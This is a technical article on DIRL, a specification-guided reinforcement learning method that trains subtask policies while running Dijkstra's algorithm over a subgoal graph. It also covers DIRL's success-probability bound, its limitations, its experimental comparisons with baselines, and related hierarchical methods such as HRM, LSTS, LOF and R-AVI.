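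Standard algorithms for finding routes minimise a sum instead, so DIRL gives each edge the cost $-\log p$. The cost of a path is then

$$c(\rho) = -\log p_1 - \dots - \log p_k = -\log(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k).$$

An edge's weight is the negative natural logarithm of its success probability. The logarithm increases with its argument, so the path with the smallest total weight has the largest product of probabilities. An edge that always succeeds has weight 0, one that succeeds 95% of the time has weight 0.051, one that succeeds 80% of the time has weight 0.223, and an impossible edge has infinite weight. Weights are never negative because probabilities never exceed 1.

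These costs include neither the number of steps nor a discount factor. In the earlier example, X was less attractive than E partly because reaching X took 40 steps and reaching E took 20. Here the longer walk counts against X only if it makes the robot fail more often.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path in a graph with non-negative edge weights. It starts from one vertex and repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed vertex. If the weights are fixed, the shortest known path to that vertex must be the best one, because any other route would have to pass through a vertex that is at least as far away. The algorithm then updates the distances of the vertices that its outgoing edges lead to, and continues until it reaches a final vertex.

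### Why the starting states matter

In their *Communications of the ACM* article, Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that the robot's chance of completing a subtask depends on the state in which it begins the subtask. The simplest way to combine learning with planning, which is to train all the edge policies first and then run Dijkstra's algorithm once, therefore fails in practice.

Suppose a policy for going from X to C works from everywhere in X except one corner, which makes up a tenth of the room. If training and testing both use random points in X, the policy's estimated success rate is 90%. But if the robot coming from A always enters X at that corner, the policy always fails. The planner would still choose the route because of the 90% estimate.

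For a robot arm, it may not even be clear how to choose random starting states. Jothimurugan and colleagues test DIRL on a simulated arm whose state consists of 25 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the block and the gap between the fingers. One subgoal is "holding the block". Checking whether a state meets this subgoal is easy, but writing down a realistic selection of such states by hand is hard. The natural way to obtain them is to have the arm pick up the block many times.

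DIRL does this for every region. Let $\rho$ be the robot's path to vertex $v$. The induced distribution $\eta_\rho$ is the distribution of states in which the robot first enters $\beta(v)$ when it follows the learned policies along $\rho$, counting only runs that get there safely. DIRL uses these as the starting states when it trains each policy that leaves $v$, so if $v$ is on the chosen route, the robot will begin the next subtask from the same distribution of states as in training.

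This also determines the order of training. The robot can't collect arrivals in X until it has learned to get there, so it has to learn A to X before X to C. Dijkstra's algorithm follows this order automatically, because it needs an edge's weight only after it has found a path to the vertex where the edge begins.

### The DIRL loop

DIRL therefore trains policies in the middle of the search, whenever the search needs the cost of another edge. It repeats the following steps:

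1. Among the vertices not yet processed, take the one that the robot can reach with the highest probability. In the first round this is the start vertex.
2. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along the best path to it.
3. Otherwise, run the learned policies along the best path to this vertex and collect the states in which the robot arrives.
4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge, starting every training episode from one of those states.
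5. Simulate each new policy to estimate its success probability, and record the extended path as a candidate route to the next vertex.

DIRL returns a path policy. It runs the first edge policy until the robot enters the next region, then switches to the second, and so on to the end of the path.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training in step 4. The basic reward is 1 if the episode completes the subtask safely and 0 otherwise. To give earlier feedback, Jothimurugan and colleagues use a shaped reward built from the scores described in the previous section. For the edge from A to X, the reward on entering state $s'$ is

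$$R(s') = q_X(s') + \min\{0,\, q_{\text{safe}}(s')\},$$

where $q_X$ is the score for reaching X and $q_{\text{safe}}$ is the score for the safety condition. The first term rises as the robot approaches X. The second is zero while the robot is safe and becomes a penalty when the safety score is negative.

Such a reward still doesn't account for walls, so a single edge can be hard to learn. But X and E have separate policies, each trained to reach only its own target, and the planner compares the two by their success rates rather than by this reward.

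This solves the shortage of practice described earlier, where the robot needed 125,000 runs to get 1,000 attempts at the second stage through X. Under DIRL, every training episode for the edge from X to C begins in X, so 1,000 attempts take 1,000 episodes, plus the runs the robot needed to learn to reach X.

### The search on the running example

With the success rates from the 2021 talk by Jothimurugan and colleagues, which the earlier worked example also used, DIRL proceeds as follows.

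| Round | Vertex processed | Chance of reaching it | Cost so far | Edges trained | Success rates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | A to X, A to E | 0.80, 0.95 |
| 2 | E | 0.95 | 0.051 | E to C | 0 |
| 3 | X | 0.80 | 0.223 | X to C | 0.95 |
| 4 | C | 0.76 | 0.274 | none | search ends |

After the first round, E looks better than X, so DIRL goes there first, as a myopic learner would. Unlike that learner, DIRL hasn't committed to E. It trains a policy from E to C, finds that the policy never succeeds, and gives the route through E infinite length. X is then the nearest vertex left, and training from there yields a route to C. The search returns the path A to X to C, with a success probability of $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$.

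### What the detour through E costs

DIRL has to train a policy from E to C before it can find out that the route is useless. In their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues train every edge for the same number of episodes. If that number is 10,000, the search above uses 40,000 episodes, and the 20,000 used on the two edges through E contribute nothing to the final policy. The fixed limit at least reduces the waste, since an impossible subtask gets no more training than any other.

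Training edges only as the search needs them saves work if an easy route turns out to be good. Suppose E did have a door to C, and the policy for that edge succeeded with probability 0.95. The robot would then reach C through E with probability 0.90. C would be nearer than X, which the robot reaches with probability 0.80, so the search would stop without training the edge from X to C. The search skips that training whenever the success rate from E to C is above about 0.84, because the full route through E is then more likely to succeed than the first leg of the route through X.

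The saving shrinks as tasks get longer. The probability of reaching a vertex can only fall along a path, so the goal is usually among the hardest vertices to reach. If a task has ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time, the robot reaches the goal on about 60% of runs. Before reaching the goal, the search processes every vertex that the robot can reach with a higher probability than the goal, including those on branches that don't lead to it.

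### Where the knowledge about the building comes from

The abstract graph alone can't determine the best path, because it is the same for both buildings described earlier. In the building with the door to C on E's side, training would find a success rate of 0 from X to C and, if the rest of the building is equally easy, 0.95 from E to C. The same program would then return the path through E, with a success probability of 0.90.

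All the information about what lies beyond each subgoal therefore comes from the measured success rates. These rates describe particular policies and may not reflect what is possible. A rate of zero means that, after its allotted training, the policy never reached C in the simulated runs from the states in which the robot arrived. Even 100 failures in 100 runs give 95% confidence only that the policy's true success rate is below about 3%.

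In the nine-room building, the robot can get from E to C. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the doors between rooms as working in both directions, and the subtask requires only that the robot reach C from E without touching the obstacle, so it could walk back through A and X. This detour, considered earlier, completes the task on about 69% of runs. DIRL would still choose X, which succeeds on 76%, whereas the staged rewards favoured E.

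A low success rate can also make the search pick a worse route when a subtask is possible but slow to learn. Suppose that E has a narrow doorway to C, and that the policy gets through it only half the time after 10,000 episodes but would reach 99% with ten times as many. The route through E scores 0.48, so DIRL picks X at 0.76 and never returns to the option that could have reached 0.94. This error is milder than the myopic learner's because DIRL trains each edge it reaches for the full budget before comparing routes, but that budget must still be large enough to distinguish hard subtasks from impossible ones.

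### A guarantee for the chosen path

DIRL's path policy comes with a lower bound. If $\rho$ is a path to a final vertex and $\pi_\rho$ is its path policy, then

$$\Pr(\text{a run of } \pi_\rho \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \;\ge\; e^{-c(\rho)}.$$

In the running example, the right-hand side is $e^{-0.274}$, or 0.76. The proof by Jothimurugan and colleagues has three steps.

1. Consider only the runs in which each edge policy completes its subtask in turn. Such a run visits the regions along $\rho$ in order and travels safely between them, so it satisfies the graph and therefore the specification. The satisfaction probability is at least the probability of these runs.
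2. The robot completes the first edge with probability $p_1$. When it does, the state in which it arrives follows the induced distribution, by definition. Because the environment is Markov, what happens next depends on that state and not on how the robot got there. The robot therefore completes the second edge with exactly the probability $p_2$ that DIRL estimates from the induced distribution. The same argument applies to every later edge.
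3. The probability of completing all the edges is therefore $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$, which equals $e^{-c(\rho)}$ by the definition of the costs.

The second step no longer has to assume that success is independent of the starting state, because DIRL measures each edge from the states that the earlier policies produce. If DIRL measured the edge from random points in X, the product could be far too high, as in the example with the bad corner.

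The result is an inequality because a run can satisfy the specification without following the plan. A robot on its way to X might pass through E and then happen to enter C. That run satisfies the specification, although the robot never completed the edge from A to X.

The bound applies to the true success probabilities, but DIRL only has estimates of them. With 100 simulated runs per edge, the figure of 0.76 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't include a time limit. If the whole task must finish within $H$ steps, the designer can give each edge its own limit, so long as the limits along the path add up to at most $H$.

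### Why the chosen path may not be the best

The theorem guarantees a certain level of performance for the path that DIRL returns, but DIRL doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, as Jothimurugan and colleagues state in their 2025 tutorial. Even if every edge policy is optimal for its own subtask, the search can choose a suboptimal path because the cost of an edge depends on how the robot reached the edge's starting vertex.

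Suppose the task continues from C to another region, D, in a building where both X and E have doors to C. The robot reaches C with probability 0.90 through E and 0.76 through X. But if it comes from E, it enters C across a gap from the exit and reaches D only half the time. If it comes from X, it enters next to the exit and reaches D 95% of the time.

| Route | Reaches C | C to D | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
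| Through E | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Through X | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

DIRL reaches C through E first and trains the edge from C to D only from those arrivals. It processes each vertex once, so it never tests how well the robot would do after arriving from X. Dijkstra's algorithm is correct because, with fixed edge costs, it is safe to keep only the lowest-cost path to each vertex. Here the costs aren't fixed, and Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the processing order as an effective heuristic. The edge policies have a similar weakness, since a policy trained only to reach C isn't rewarded for entering it at a spot that makes the next edge easier.

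The designer can avoid this error by rewriting the formula as "(X, then C, then D) or (E, then C, then D)". The graph then has a separate vertex for C on each route, so DIRL can train the last stage on arrivals from both. But the graph grows quickly if the designer does this everywhere. For ten stages of three alternatives, keeping every history separate takes 88,573 vertices instead of 31.

A planner could instead try to predict where each route will leave the robot and how well it will do from there, but this is difficult. For example, *SpecMAGIC* (2026) plans for several agents at once. To evaluate a plan with several steps, its planner would have to estimate the value of later subtasks at states the agents have not yet observed, and the errors can accumulate from one subtask to the next. DIRL avoids such predictions by running the policies and observing where the robot ends up, but it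 does this only for the path it currently considers best.

DIRL also chooses one plan for a whole region, even if different plans would work better from different states in it. Suppose the robot can start anywhere in A, and both X and E have doors to C. From the left half of A, it completes the task 95% of the time through X and 55% through E. From the right half, these probabilities are reversed. If it starts in each half equally often, either path succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that chose the path based on the robot's starting position would succeed 95% of the time. DIRL can't return such a policy because it commits to a single path, and its edge policies can adapt how the robot moves but not which region it heads for. Jothimurugan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest that a modified algorithm could overcome it.

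### Restarting from observed states

To train the edge from X to C, DIRL has to begin thousands of episodes in X. The usual simulator described in the first section can only reset the robot to its starting region, so DIRL makes the stronger assumption that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited. A software simulator can often do this by saving and reloading its state. With a physical robot, someone would have to carry it back to the same spot and restore everything else that has changed.

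Jothimurugan and colleagues had called this "a key limitation" by 2023 and described a way around it. The robot starts in A, follows the learned policies to X, and begins practising from wherever it arrives. If it fails to reach X, it starts again. The arrivals have the same distribution as before, so the lower bound still holds, but each episode takes longer. With a success rate of 0.8, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average to reach X. If every attempt takes 40 steps, that adds 50 steps to a 40-step practice episode.

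The overhead grows with the depth of the graph. If the robot must first complete ten edges that each succeed 90% of the time, only 35% of attempts reach the vertex where the next subtask begins. The robot therefore needs nearly three attempts on average for each practice episode, and each successful attempt repeats all ten earlier subtasks.

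## How much did planning help in the experiments?

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DIRL in two simulated buildings and on a simulated robot arm. DIRL learned every task they describe as difficult, while the methods they compared it with failed on most of the longer ones. It is less clear how much of this difference is due to planning, because DIRL also splits the task into pieces, which could help even with no route to choose.

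### The tasks

In both buildings, the state is the robot's position $(x,y)$. An action sets a speed $v$ and a direction $\theta$ and moves the robot by exactly $(v\cos\theta, v\sin\theta)$. The team set five tasks in the nine-room building from the running example.

| Task in the nine-room building | What it tests |
|---|---|
| X, then back to A | Memory of which stage the robot is in |
| X or E | A choice with no later consequences |
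| X or E, then C, ignoring the obstacle | A choice between equally hard subgoals, only one of which leads on |
| X, avoiding the obstacle | A single subtask with a safety condition |
| X or E, then C, avoiding the obstacle | The running example, where the harder subgoal is the right one |

The experiments in the 16-room building test the effect of task length. Each task is made up of segments with the same form as the running example. In each segment, the robot must reach the diagonally opposite room through either of the other two corners of the rectangle between them. The last column below gives the calculated average reliability each stage needs for the robot to complete the whole task 80% of the time.

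| Specification | Segments | Edges in the graph | Stages in a row | Success needed per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 97% |

The team ran these five specifications twice, once with all the doors open and once with many of them blocked.

The robot arm's state has 25 numbers, and its action has four, which set the gripper's target position and how wide it opens. In the basic pick-and-place task, the arm must move its gripper over a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a random goal. A second version uses a fixed goal. In a third, the arm lifts the block and then carries it through either of two pairs of locations.

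For the buildings, DIRL trained small neural networks with augmented random search, which tries random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that score best. For the arm, it used TD3, which learns a policy together with estimates of its value. The results are averages over ten runs for each building task and five for each arm task.

### The baselines and the results

The team compared DIRL with five other methods:

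- SPECTRL, which trains one policy on the compiler's shaped reward;
- TLTL, which uses the score of the whole formula as the reward and gives the policy no memory;
- QRM, which learns separate value estimates for each state of a reward machine;
- HRM, which learns separate policies for the steps of a reward machine and learns by trial and error which to use next;
- R-AVI, which plans over subgoal regions.

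QRM and HRM also ran in versions that use counterfactual experiences.

In the nine-room building, most methods did reasonably well on "X or E" and on "X, avoiding the obstacle". When the robot also had to continue to C, R-AVI was the only baseline that learned the version without the obstacle, and no baseline learned the version with it. DIRL learned both versions within about 2.5 million simulator steps.

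In the 16-room building, no baseline scaled beyond the second specification, which is one segment long. The main text of the 2021 paper describes the specifications as one to five segments long, but its appendix shows that the first is only half a segment. DIRL reached a success rate of at least 80% on all five specifications. The longest took roughly three million steps, or about 190,000 per edge in the graph.

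Jothimurugan and colleagues found that the number of steps DIRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. This is partly because each edge has a fixed training budget, so the total grows in proportion to the edges as long as the same budget is enough for short and long tasks. Longer tasks might have needed a larger budget per edge, because each stage must be more reliable, but DIRL handled four segments without a large increase in training per edge.

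Blocking the doors made little difference to DIRL, which again learned good policies for all five specifications. The plots of how many samples it needed cover the same range in both versions, up to about three million steps.

On the arm, DIRL learned all three tasks, while the baselines were ineffective. DIRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples to learn pick-and-place, according to a 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues. The task with a choice of locations took the longest.

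SPECTRL performed poorly, although Jothimurugan and colleagues had reported in the original SPECTRL paper that it scaled well with the size of the specification. The navigation tasks in that paper were in open space, where heading straight for the next target usually works. In a building with walls and several alternatives, SPECTRL could complete only one segment. The team says this is because SPECTRL neither divides the learning problem nor plans over the specification.

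### Splitting or planning?

Basic pick-and-place has four stages in a fixed order, so its abstract graph is a chain with only one path. Dijkstra's algorithm therefore makes no difference there, and DIRL's advantage must come from how it splits the task and trains the parts. The graph for the fixed-goal version is also a chain. The third version offers a choice between two pairs of locations, but nothing in its description suggests that either pair is a dead end.

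HRM failed on the arm even though it also learns separate policies for separate steps, and a chain has only one path, so it could not have chosen a wrong one. Splitting the task into steps is therefore not enough to explain the gap between HRM and DIRL. DIRL also finishes training one stage before it starts the next, begins each practice episode where the previous stage ended, and gives each stage its own shaped reward. The team used published implementations of most baselines, so the underlying learning algorithms may have differed too. Any of these factors could have contributed to the gap.

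*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) provides separate evidence for splitting a task. The researchers added random noise to a robot's movement in a nine-room building and tried to prove a lower bound on the probability that its policy would reach the target safely. A policy trained on the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the search for a proof ran out of time. After dividing the task along the edges of an abstract graph, they proved a lower bound for each edge's policy. This shows that shorter subtasks are easier to verify, but it does not measure how quickly a robot learns them.

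Only a task with branches can test whether planning helps the robot choose the right subgoal. The 16-room building with all its doors open has branches, but the robot can continue from either corner, so a wrong choice does little harm. The baselines probably fail there because the task is long.

The nine-room building gives better evidence. Some baselines apparently learned a single segment when the doors were open, but all the baselines failed on the running example in this building, where E has no door to C. R-AVI, the only baseline that plans over subgoals using learned policies, was also the only one to learn the task in which X and E are equally hard to reach. One would expect both results if the choice of subgoal were the obstacle. However, the two buildings differ in other ways, and R-AVI failed on the running example even though it plans.

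No experiment in the 2021 paper separates the two effects. Jothimurugan and colleagues say the learning curve for the running example validates their design choices, but it compares DIRL with other complete methods. They do not show a curve for DIRL without its planner or for the simpler version that trains every edge first and then searches the graph once.

A direct test of planning would keep DIRL's edge policies and replace the planner with a rule that always takes the easiest next edge. On the running example, this test would need no extra training, and the robot would go to E.

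How much the planner helped would depend on the building. If every segment had one good corner and one dead end, a robot choosing at random would pick correctly in all four segments only one time in 16. If all the doors were open, it could choose at random and lose very little.

### How fair was the comparison?

DIRL could restart training from observed states, which gave it a clear advantage. On the longest 16-room task, if each stage takes 20 steps and succeeds 97% of the time, training without restarts would take about five times as many steps on average, or about 15 million instead of three million. The baselines still had not learned the task after about 20 million steps, where the plots end. Restarts therefore probably account for much of DIRL's speed, but not for the whole difference in results.

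The reward machines for QRM and HRM are harder to judge. The team wrote them by hand, with continuous rewards that give feedback before a stage is complete. Such rewards should help a learner, but their quality depends on who writes them, and different rewards might have worked better.

The experimental setup mostly favoured the baseline, R-AVI. The team gave it DIRL's abstract graph and subgoal regions, and ran it only on tasks where it could start from any of those regions. They also plotted how often R-AVI reached the final region, whether or not it had completed the earlier stages safely. This is an upper bound on its satisfaction probability, so DIRL's true lead was at least as large as the plots show. For the same reason, R-AVI's success on the task without the obstacle is slightly less certain than it looks.

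DIRL's curves can understate how many samples it needs in practice. Because DIRL returns a policy only when its search ends, each point on a curve comes from a separate run with a different training budget. In the nine-room building, the budgets were 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000, 24,000 and 30,000 episodes per edge. Someone who did not know the right budget and tried each in turn would use 93,000 episodes per edge, about three times the largest budget. The plotted totals count the samples used to train the edge policies, with no mention of the extra runs used to estimate those policies' success rates.

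The team tried to equalise episode lengths. If DIRL had $m$ steps to practise one edge, and the longest path had $d$ edges, the baselines had $m \cdot d$ steps, plus a small margin, to attempt the whole task.

### What happened when others ran DIRL

*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses DIRL as a baseline for its own method, LSTS, which repeatedly shifts practice towards the most promising subtask. In the paper's grid world, the agent must pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. Every method used the same learning algorithm, PPO, so this comparison avoids one of the uncertainties in the 2021 one. The results are averages over ten trials.

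| Method | Interactions (millions) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 | 96% |
| DIRL, stopping each subtask once learned | 4.06 | 95% |
| DIRL | 5.47 | 94% |
| QRM | 50 | 5% |
| Reward based on distance to the automaton's goal | 50 | 0% |
| PPO without the task structure | 50 | 0% |

Shukla and colleagues' finding that DIRL solved the task is strong support for it, since they were promoting a competing method, LSTS. Their experiments also show how much a fixed training budget can waste, because ending training on each subtask once the policy had stopped improving saved about a quarter of the interactions. LSTS needed half as many interactions as DIRL, although they describe the saving over their baselines, including DIRL, as "orders of magnitude".

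The experiment supports splitting the task more than it supports planning. Both keys open the door, so choosing the first, which is farther from it, makes the task longer but not impossible. LSTS also did as well as DIRL, which searches for the most reliable path, even though LSTS drops the remaining alternatives once it has one good route to a subgoal. LSTS reaches each new subtask by following its learned policies from the beginning of the task, so restarting from observed states is not necessary for splitting to help.

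The same team compared the methods on two simulated robots. On a wheeled robot that collects a key and drives to a goal, LSTS needed about two million fewer interactions than the improved version of DIRL to reach the target success rate. On an arm that pushes two objects into place in a fixed order, it needed about 500,000 fewer. A search-and-rescue task with 24 possible routes would have been a better test of planning, but the team's results for it do not include DIRL.

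DIRL did much worse in a 100-room building. Ambadkar and colleagues ran it with PPO on a specification with two separate choices of subgoal, where each region covered several rooms. Its success rate was close to zero on a fixed layout. On five random layouts it levelled off at about 20%, compared with about 60% when their program also refined the specification. In four of the five, the main problem was one edge out of the central region, which often succeeded only 10–15% of the time and so limited the success rate of every route that used it.

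LSTS did no better on the fixed layout. It spread its practice over too many edges and never completed the later ones, even with the refinement program. DIRL trained edge by edge, which gave that program enough successful runs to use.

Some of DIRL's difficulty may have come from too little training. Ambadkar and colleagues trained policies for 80,000 to 120,000 steps. The 2021 experiments in the much smaller 16-room building allowed up to 120,000 steps per edge at the lowest setting and up to 1.44 million at the highest.

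## Which other methods plan above the learner, and how do they differ?

DIRL chooses its route using success rates that it measures by running the robot. Several other methods also put a decision-maker above a set of learned skills, but they differ in how it gets information about the environment. It may learn by trial and error which skill to use next, or it may plan with a model that is based on measurements, derived from mathematical proofs, or written by hand.

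The skills in most of these methods are called options. An option is a policy together with the states in which it can start and a rule for when it ends. DIRL's edge policies are options in this sense.

### Learning the choice by trial and error

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), by Toro Icarte and colleagues, trains one option for each transition between two states of a reward machine, with no model at the upper level. The option for moving from $u$ to $u'$ earns a bonus when the machine enters $u'$, and the designer can add a penalty for entering a different state. All the options learn at once from the counterfactual experiences described earlier.

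The upper level uses Q-learning. Each time an option ends, the upper level updates its estimate of that option's value, using the reward collected while the option ran and the value of the best option available next. These estimates depend on the robot's position, so the robot can learn to fetch coffee first when it starts on one side of a building and mail first when it starts on the other, whereas DIRL would commit to one order.

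The options are the weak point. Suppose a robot has to bring coffee to an office, and the building has two coffee machines. (The distances are invented for illustration.)

| | Near machine | Far machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the robot to the machine | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the machine to the office | 12 | 4 |
| Value of a reward of 1 for getting coffee, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Value of a reward of 1 for delivering it, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |

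The coffee option earns its bonus at either machine, so it learns to use the near one, even though this makes the whole errand take 15 steps instead of nine. The upper level can't correct this because "get coffee" is a single option. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar example to explain why HRM can settle on a poor policy even when there are only finitely many states, and they call the approach "myopic". They had given a similar warning about hierarchical methods in general in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

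HRM has the same problem in the running example with the four-state reward machine described earlier. Entering X and entering E both move that machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, so HRM trains one option for both, and the option goes to E. If E is a dead end, no upper-level choice leads to C.

A designer can avoid this by giving X and E separate machine states. The upper level can then choose between them, but it still has to find the right one by chance. If a long task has a dead end at every stage and a reward only at the end, randomly chosen subgoals rarely earn that reward, just as random actions rarely do, even if every option works perfectly. DIRL, by contrast, would discover the dead ends one stage at a time.

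Finishing each subgoal as fast as possible can be a mistake even when the subgoals have only one possible order. Toro Icarte and colleagues had a simulated robot run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. HRM completed about six laps because it ran at full speed to each point and then overshot. A single policy trained with counterfactual experiences learned to slow down before each turn and completed nine. In another task, the robot had to pass a row of markers and received its reward at the last one. Full speed was the right strategy throughout, so HRM did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. The single policy sometimes finished in 120 steps but was unreliable.

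*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method that has the same abbreviation but lets one reward machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. A hand-written hierarchy led to faster learning than the equivalent single machine. The method could also learn some hierarchies from experience in cases where learning the single machine was not feasible.

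### Practising the subtask that shows most promise

The upper level in LSTS, the method of Shukla and colleagues, decides what the robot should practise. It consists of a "teacher" program that keeps one number for each subtask currently open to practice. The robot trains on the chosen subtask for a short time and earns an average return $g$, and the teacher then updates the subtask's number:

$$Q \leftarrow \alpha g + (1-\alpha)Q.$$

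The teacher usually picks the subtask with the highest number but occasionally picks one at random. Once the robot succeeds often enough on a subtask and has stopped improving, the teacher marks that subtask as learned and makes the subtasks that follow it available.

In the running example, the teacher starts with the edges from A to X and from A to E. The robot makes faster progress towards E, so E gets most of the practice at first. Once the robot has learned to reach E, the teacher opens the edge from E to C, where every attempt returns zero. Practice shifts to the edge from A to X as soon as the robot has some success there, so the dead end doesn't use up the full training budget that it would in DIRL. But the teacher doesn't look ahead. When the edge from X to C opens, it also starts at zero, so practice is split between the two edges into C until the robot first reaches C from X.

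LSTS drops the alternatives once the robot has learned one good route to a vertex, so it keeps the first good route, which may not be the best. In the earlier example of a task that continues from C to D, E was the easier way to C but gave a worse chance of finishing than X. If the robot learned the route through E first, LSTS would discard X before the robot could discover that X was better. Shukla and colleagues suggest practising such subtasks less often instead of dropping them, which could find the best policy in the long run.

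They also state that the finished sequence of policies succeeds with probability at least $\eta$, the threshold at which a subtask counts as learned. This holds if each subtask's success rate includes the stages before it. If each stage meets the threshold only on its own, three stages at 95% guarantee an overall success rate of only about 86%.

In a variant of LSTS, the robot continues to the next subtask after reaching a subgoal instead of starting again. This reduced the interactions needed in the grid world by about a tenth.

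### Planning with learned costs

*The Logical Options Framework* (LOF; Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) does build a model. It trains one option for each subgoal, so "go to X" and "go to E" are separate skills even if they lead to the same automaton state. It also learns the total reward $R_o(s)$ that the robot collects while carrying out each option $o$ from state $s$. If every step gives a reward of −1, this total is minus the number of steps.

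The upper level then runs value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly improves its estimates of how good each state is. Let $f$ be the automaton state, $s_o$ the state in which option $o$ ends, and $f'$ the automaton state after that. Without discounting, and without outside events such as a phone call that cancels part of the errand, the update is

$$Q_k(f,s,o) = R_F(f)\,R_o(s) + V_{k-1}(f',s_o), \qquad V_k(f,s) = \max_o Q_k(f,s,o),$$

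where $R_F(f)$ is a positive weight, which can be 1 throughout.

If the running example has an open door at E, the robot can get from E to C in 100 steps by going back through A and X. If we count only the options that advance the task, the estimates at A change as follows.

| | Go to X | Go to E |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | −40 | −20 |
| After two rounds | −40 − 40 = −80 | −20 − 100 = −120 |

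After one round, E looks better, as it does to a myopic learner. The second round adds the time it takes to get from each subgoal to C, and X then looks better. This takes a little arithmetic but no further practice, because the program already has the time each option takes from each place.

Araki and colleagues prove that LOF's policy completes the task and earns as much as the best possible policy, under the following conditions:

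- each option always reaches its subgoal;
- the upper level's best policy always finishes the task;
- each subgoal is a single state.

Negative rewards help ensure the first two. If every step has a negative reward and the run ends only on success, a run that never succeeds has an infinitely negative return. But that argument holds only if a route exists. With a locked door at E, no option can get from E to C, so the theorem doesn't apply. However, a planner that recorded the infinitely negative return would still avoid E.

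The third condition rules out the kind of myopia seen in HRM. This myopia can arise when a subgoal is a large region, because the easiest place to enter the region may be a bad place to start toward the next subgoal. If the subgoal is a single state, the robot starts from that state whichever route it took, so taking the easiest route doesn't make the next subgoal harder to reach.

This condition failed in experiments on two simulated robot arms, where the subgoals were small spheres instead of single states. LOF learned about ten times faster than a reward-machine method, but the reward-machine method eventually achieved a higher return. LOF was faster partly because its options earned rewards at subgoals, while the reward-machine method earned one only at the end. Araki and colleagues suggest that the reward-machine method's single policy could use the arm's momentum to swing through one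 subgoal towards the next.

The LOF experiments also included a kind of test missing from the DIRL experiments. A "greedy" version used learned options but always went to the nearest next subgoal. It learned as quickly as LOF, but its returns levelled off at a lower value because it chose poor routes in the tasks with an "or". One of these, "deliver package a or b, then c", has the same form as the running example. This is good evidence that planning helps in choosing subgoals. However, the difference was small on the robot arms, and a poor choice in these tasks made the route longer but not impossible.

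Because the options don't depend on the automaton, LOF can reuse them for a new task with the same subgoals. It found a new upper-level policy in 10 to 50 rounds of planning, with no new samples from the environment. A version that used Q-learning at the upper level needed about 50 to 250 rounds. The greedy version needed none, but its routes could be arbitrarily bad. *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for how well specification-guided reinforcement learning generalises beyond its training tasks.

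### Allowing for where the robot enters a region

Robots usually aim for regions instead of exact points, so a planner must account for differences between states in the same region. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2020), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat each subgoal region as one abstract state and each option as an action that leads from one region to another. With finitely many regions and options, value iteration is easy even if the robot's states and actions are continuous.

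However, these abstract states are not Markov. In the paper's example, a car that can't reverse has to drive through a series of doorways. It reaches the next doorway easily if it is facing it, but has to turn round first if it is facing the other way. The chance of success therefore depends on the car's heading, but the abstract state specifies only the region. Giving every heading its own region would require infinitely many regions.

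Robust abstract value iteration (R-AVI) handles this by calculating with ranges. For each option, it takes the worst and best results over all the starting states in a region, and runs value iteration once with each. It then chooses the option with the highest worst-case value:

$$V_{\inf}(r) = \max_o \Big[R_{\inf}(r,o) + \sum_{r'} T_{\inf}(r,o,r')\,V_{\inf}(r')\Big].$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are regions, $R_{\inf}$ is the lowest expected reward from any state in $r$, and $T_{\inf}$ is the lowest discounted probability of reaching $r'$.

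For example, suppose a robot can go through doorway P or doorway Q, and reaches either with a discounted probability of 0.9. The value of continuing to the goal is between 0.2 and 0.9 from P, depending on the robot's heading, and between 0.5 and 0.6 from Q. The whole route is worth 0.18 to 0.81 through P and 0.45 to 0.54 through Q, so R-AVI chooses Q, whose worst case is better. This is sensible if the robot may arrive at P facing the wrong way, but P is the better route if the robot always arrives there facing the right way.

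The method comes with a bound on what it can lose. Let $n$ be the number of regions, and let $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest gaps between the best and worst cases for transitions and rewards. If $n\varepsilon_T < 1-\gamma$, the policy's value falls short of the best policy that uses the same options by at most

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_R + n\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma-n\,\varepsilon_T)}.$$

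The bound is useful only if the regions are very uniform. With ten regions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both gaps at 0.001, it is about 1.12. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. With gaps of 0.0001, it falls to about 0.10. Another theorem compares R-AVI with the best policy of any kind, but it requires a deterministic environment and bottleneck regions that every route to the goal passes through.

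Jothimurugan and colleagues use the theory mainly to guide their choice of regions. In their room experiments, small regions in the doorways worked best. Small regions in the room centres gave quick learning but lower rewards, and regions that covered whole rooms did poorly.

Finding the exact worst case is rarely practical with continuous states, so the team also designed a version called alternating abstract value iteration (A-AVI). It repeats the following cycle:

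1. Train the options from a collection of starting states in each region.
2. Estimate the average result of each option and plan with those averages.
3. Run the plan, record where the robot enters each region, and add those states to the collection.

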